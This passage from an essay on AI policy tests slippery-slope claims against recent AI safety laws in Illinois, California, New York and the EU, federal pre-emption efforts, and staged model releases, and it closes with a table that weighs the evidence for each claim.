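Illinois moved in the direction opponents of regulation feared. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a law that follows the same template as California's and New York's but adds mandatory outside audits. The auditors will check whether companies follow their own published safety frameworks, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California already required companies to publish such frameworks, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts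 AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that companies may be able to combine their compliance programmes. The earlier laws therefore probably made audits cheaper to require.

It is harder to find anyone who changed sides for that reason. People were demanding audits before SB 53, and they may have just kept trying until a state agreed. Varona (2026) reports in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* that the Illinois House vote was unanimous. Some of those legislators may have opposed audits a year earlier, but the unanimous vote doesn't show which ones, or why they changed their minds. The law also stops cities and counties from regulating AI, so opponents of regulation got something too. This resembles the two-sided bargains Volokh recommends, whether or not anyone planned it.

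California's 2026 laws could lead to compulsory audits in a similar way. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent assessments, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405 creates the register of auditors. CIO Dive notes that companies could already seek outside testing. Technology trade associations nevertheless opposed SB 813, while AI safety groups supported it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The associations may have had other objections, but a slippery-slope argument would explain their opposition. Once the state has standards and a list of qualified auditors, legislators can make audits compulsory at a much lower cost.

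Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 could lead to another slippery slope. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) quotes his warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to extend any law on large models to small ones. Newsom didn't do so in SB 53, which keeps the high computing threshold. However, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) says a state department must recommend updates to the law every year, so officials will have regular chances to widen or narrow it.

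### Pushback from Washington and delay in Europe

State AI laws have also strengthened the case for a federal override. In testimony to Congress, Thierer warned of a "Sacramento Effect", in which state and local mandates burden AI companies across the country, and asked Congress to intervene. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Supporters of strict state rules therefore have to consider whether each new state law makes an override more likely. But the administration might have wanted one even if only California had acted.

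On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". Illinois will require frontier developers to have outside audits from 2028, so promising an auditor probably added little to what the companies would have to do anyway. The accord could make a federal audit law more likely by making audits normal. It could equally reduce demand for one, as the thermostat model predicts, by convincing people that somebody has dealt with the problem. The accord is too recent for us to tell which effect it will have.

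The European Union delayed some AI rules and added others in a single amending law. Its AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and bans some practices. The National Law Review reported that the amending law, the Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

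The new bans are weak evidence of a slope. An opponent of regulation could argue that legislators added them easily because the AI Act already had a list of banned practices, but many people would support those bans even if they had never heard of the Act. The postponement is equally weak evidence that the Act is unravelling, because the duties remain in law. To establish a slope in either direction, we would need to find European legislators whose votes depended on what the original Act had done.

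### Judging a bill by its supporters

Volokh uses "slippery-slope inefficiency" to describe the loss of a good first step because people fear the next one. This may help explain what happened to SB 1047. On a Lawfare podcast, Ball called transparency about safety plans a good idea for the industry. But in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he called the bill sweeping and welcomed its veto. He had also written that an attorney general could handle narrow problems better than a permanent AI agency. SB 53 requires developers to be transparent about their safety plans, leaves penalties to the attorney general and gives no agency broad power to make new rules. Leaving out the agency power that critics expected to grow may have made the transparency requirement easier to pass, although developers had lobbied for other changes too.

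Few voters have time to examine a bill this closely. Volokh suggests that they may sensibly rely on what he calls the ad hominem heuristic, a presumption against even modest proposals from people who want something more radical. If a group that wants B is campaigning for A, it may know of some way A will help bring about B. Volokh accepts that this heuristic could make politics nastier, because people would spend more time attacking a bill's supporters than discussing its contents. People who are embarrassed to use the heuristic may also hide it behind other objections.

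Both sides in the AI debate have given each other reasons to use this heuristic. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, told City & State that New York had shown SB 53 to be "merely a first step". Anyone who fears heavy regulation could take that as a reason to oppose the next modest bill he supports. His co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, complained that technology companies and venture capitalists were trying to write their own safety laws, which could lead Gounardes's supporters to distrust any moderate national standard that the industry backs. Kevin Frazier, a host of the Lawfare podcast, said that SB 1047 "became a litmus test".

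If everyone used the heuristic, a compromise like SB 53 might never pass. Opponents of regulation would reject it because safety advocates wanted more, and safety advocates would reject it because AI developers had influenced the wording. Both sides would lose a bill they might have preferred to the status quo.

The heuristic can also lead people to overestimate a group's influence because its goals are ambitious. Even if a group strongly wants compulsory licences, that is a reason to oppose its transparency bill only if the bill would make licences more likely, for instance by funding an office that could later issue them.

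### The same test in both directions

A fair test of any slope claim is whether its proponents can identify a mechanism, a decision-maker who would switch positions, and evidence that the first step caused the switch. The table shows the results of this test for four claims about regulation and two about deployment.

| Claim | Mechanism | Who would have to switch | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
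| A frontier regulator will spread to ordinary AI uses | Political-power | Legislators or officials who wanted narrow rules | None yet |
| Other states will copy California | Cost-lowering or attitude-altering | Governors and legislators elsewhere | Good evidence of copying, which narrowed New York's law |
| Licences will entrench large companies | Political-power | Officials who would otherwise let rivals in | No frontier licences to examine |
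| Global limits will lead to mass surveillance | Enforcement-need | People who wanted limits without surveillance | No global limits to examine |
| AI prescription renewals in Utah led to new AI prescriptions | Attitude-altering | State officials | The second followed, but the same office may have accepted both from the start |
| Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview led to a public one | Cost-lowering | Anthropic's leaders | The company had announced its goal beforehand |

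Only the claim about copying comes close to passing, and its critics had expected copying to spread stricter rules. A later step has occurred for both deployment claims, but not yet for most of the claims against regulation. However, neither deployment claim involves a decision-maker who clearly changed course because of the first step.

However, missing evidence counts more against a slippery-slope claim about legislators than against one about AI companies. Legislators publish drafts, hold hearings and vote by name, so if an earlier AI law had won over many of them, researchers should eventually be able to find some who said so. A company can change its mind about a release in a private meeting, and outsiders may never learn who objected or what persuaded them.
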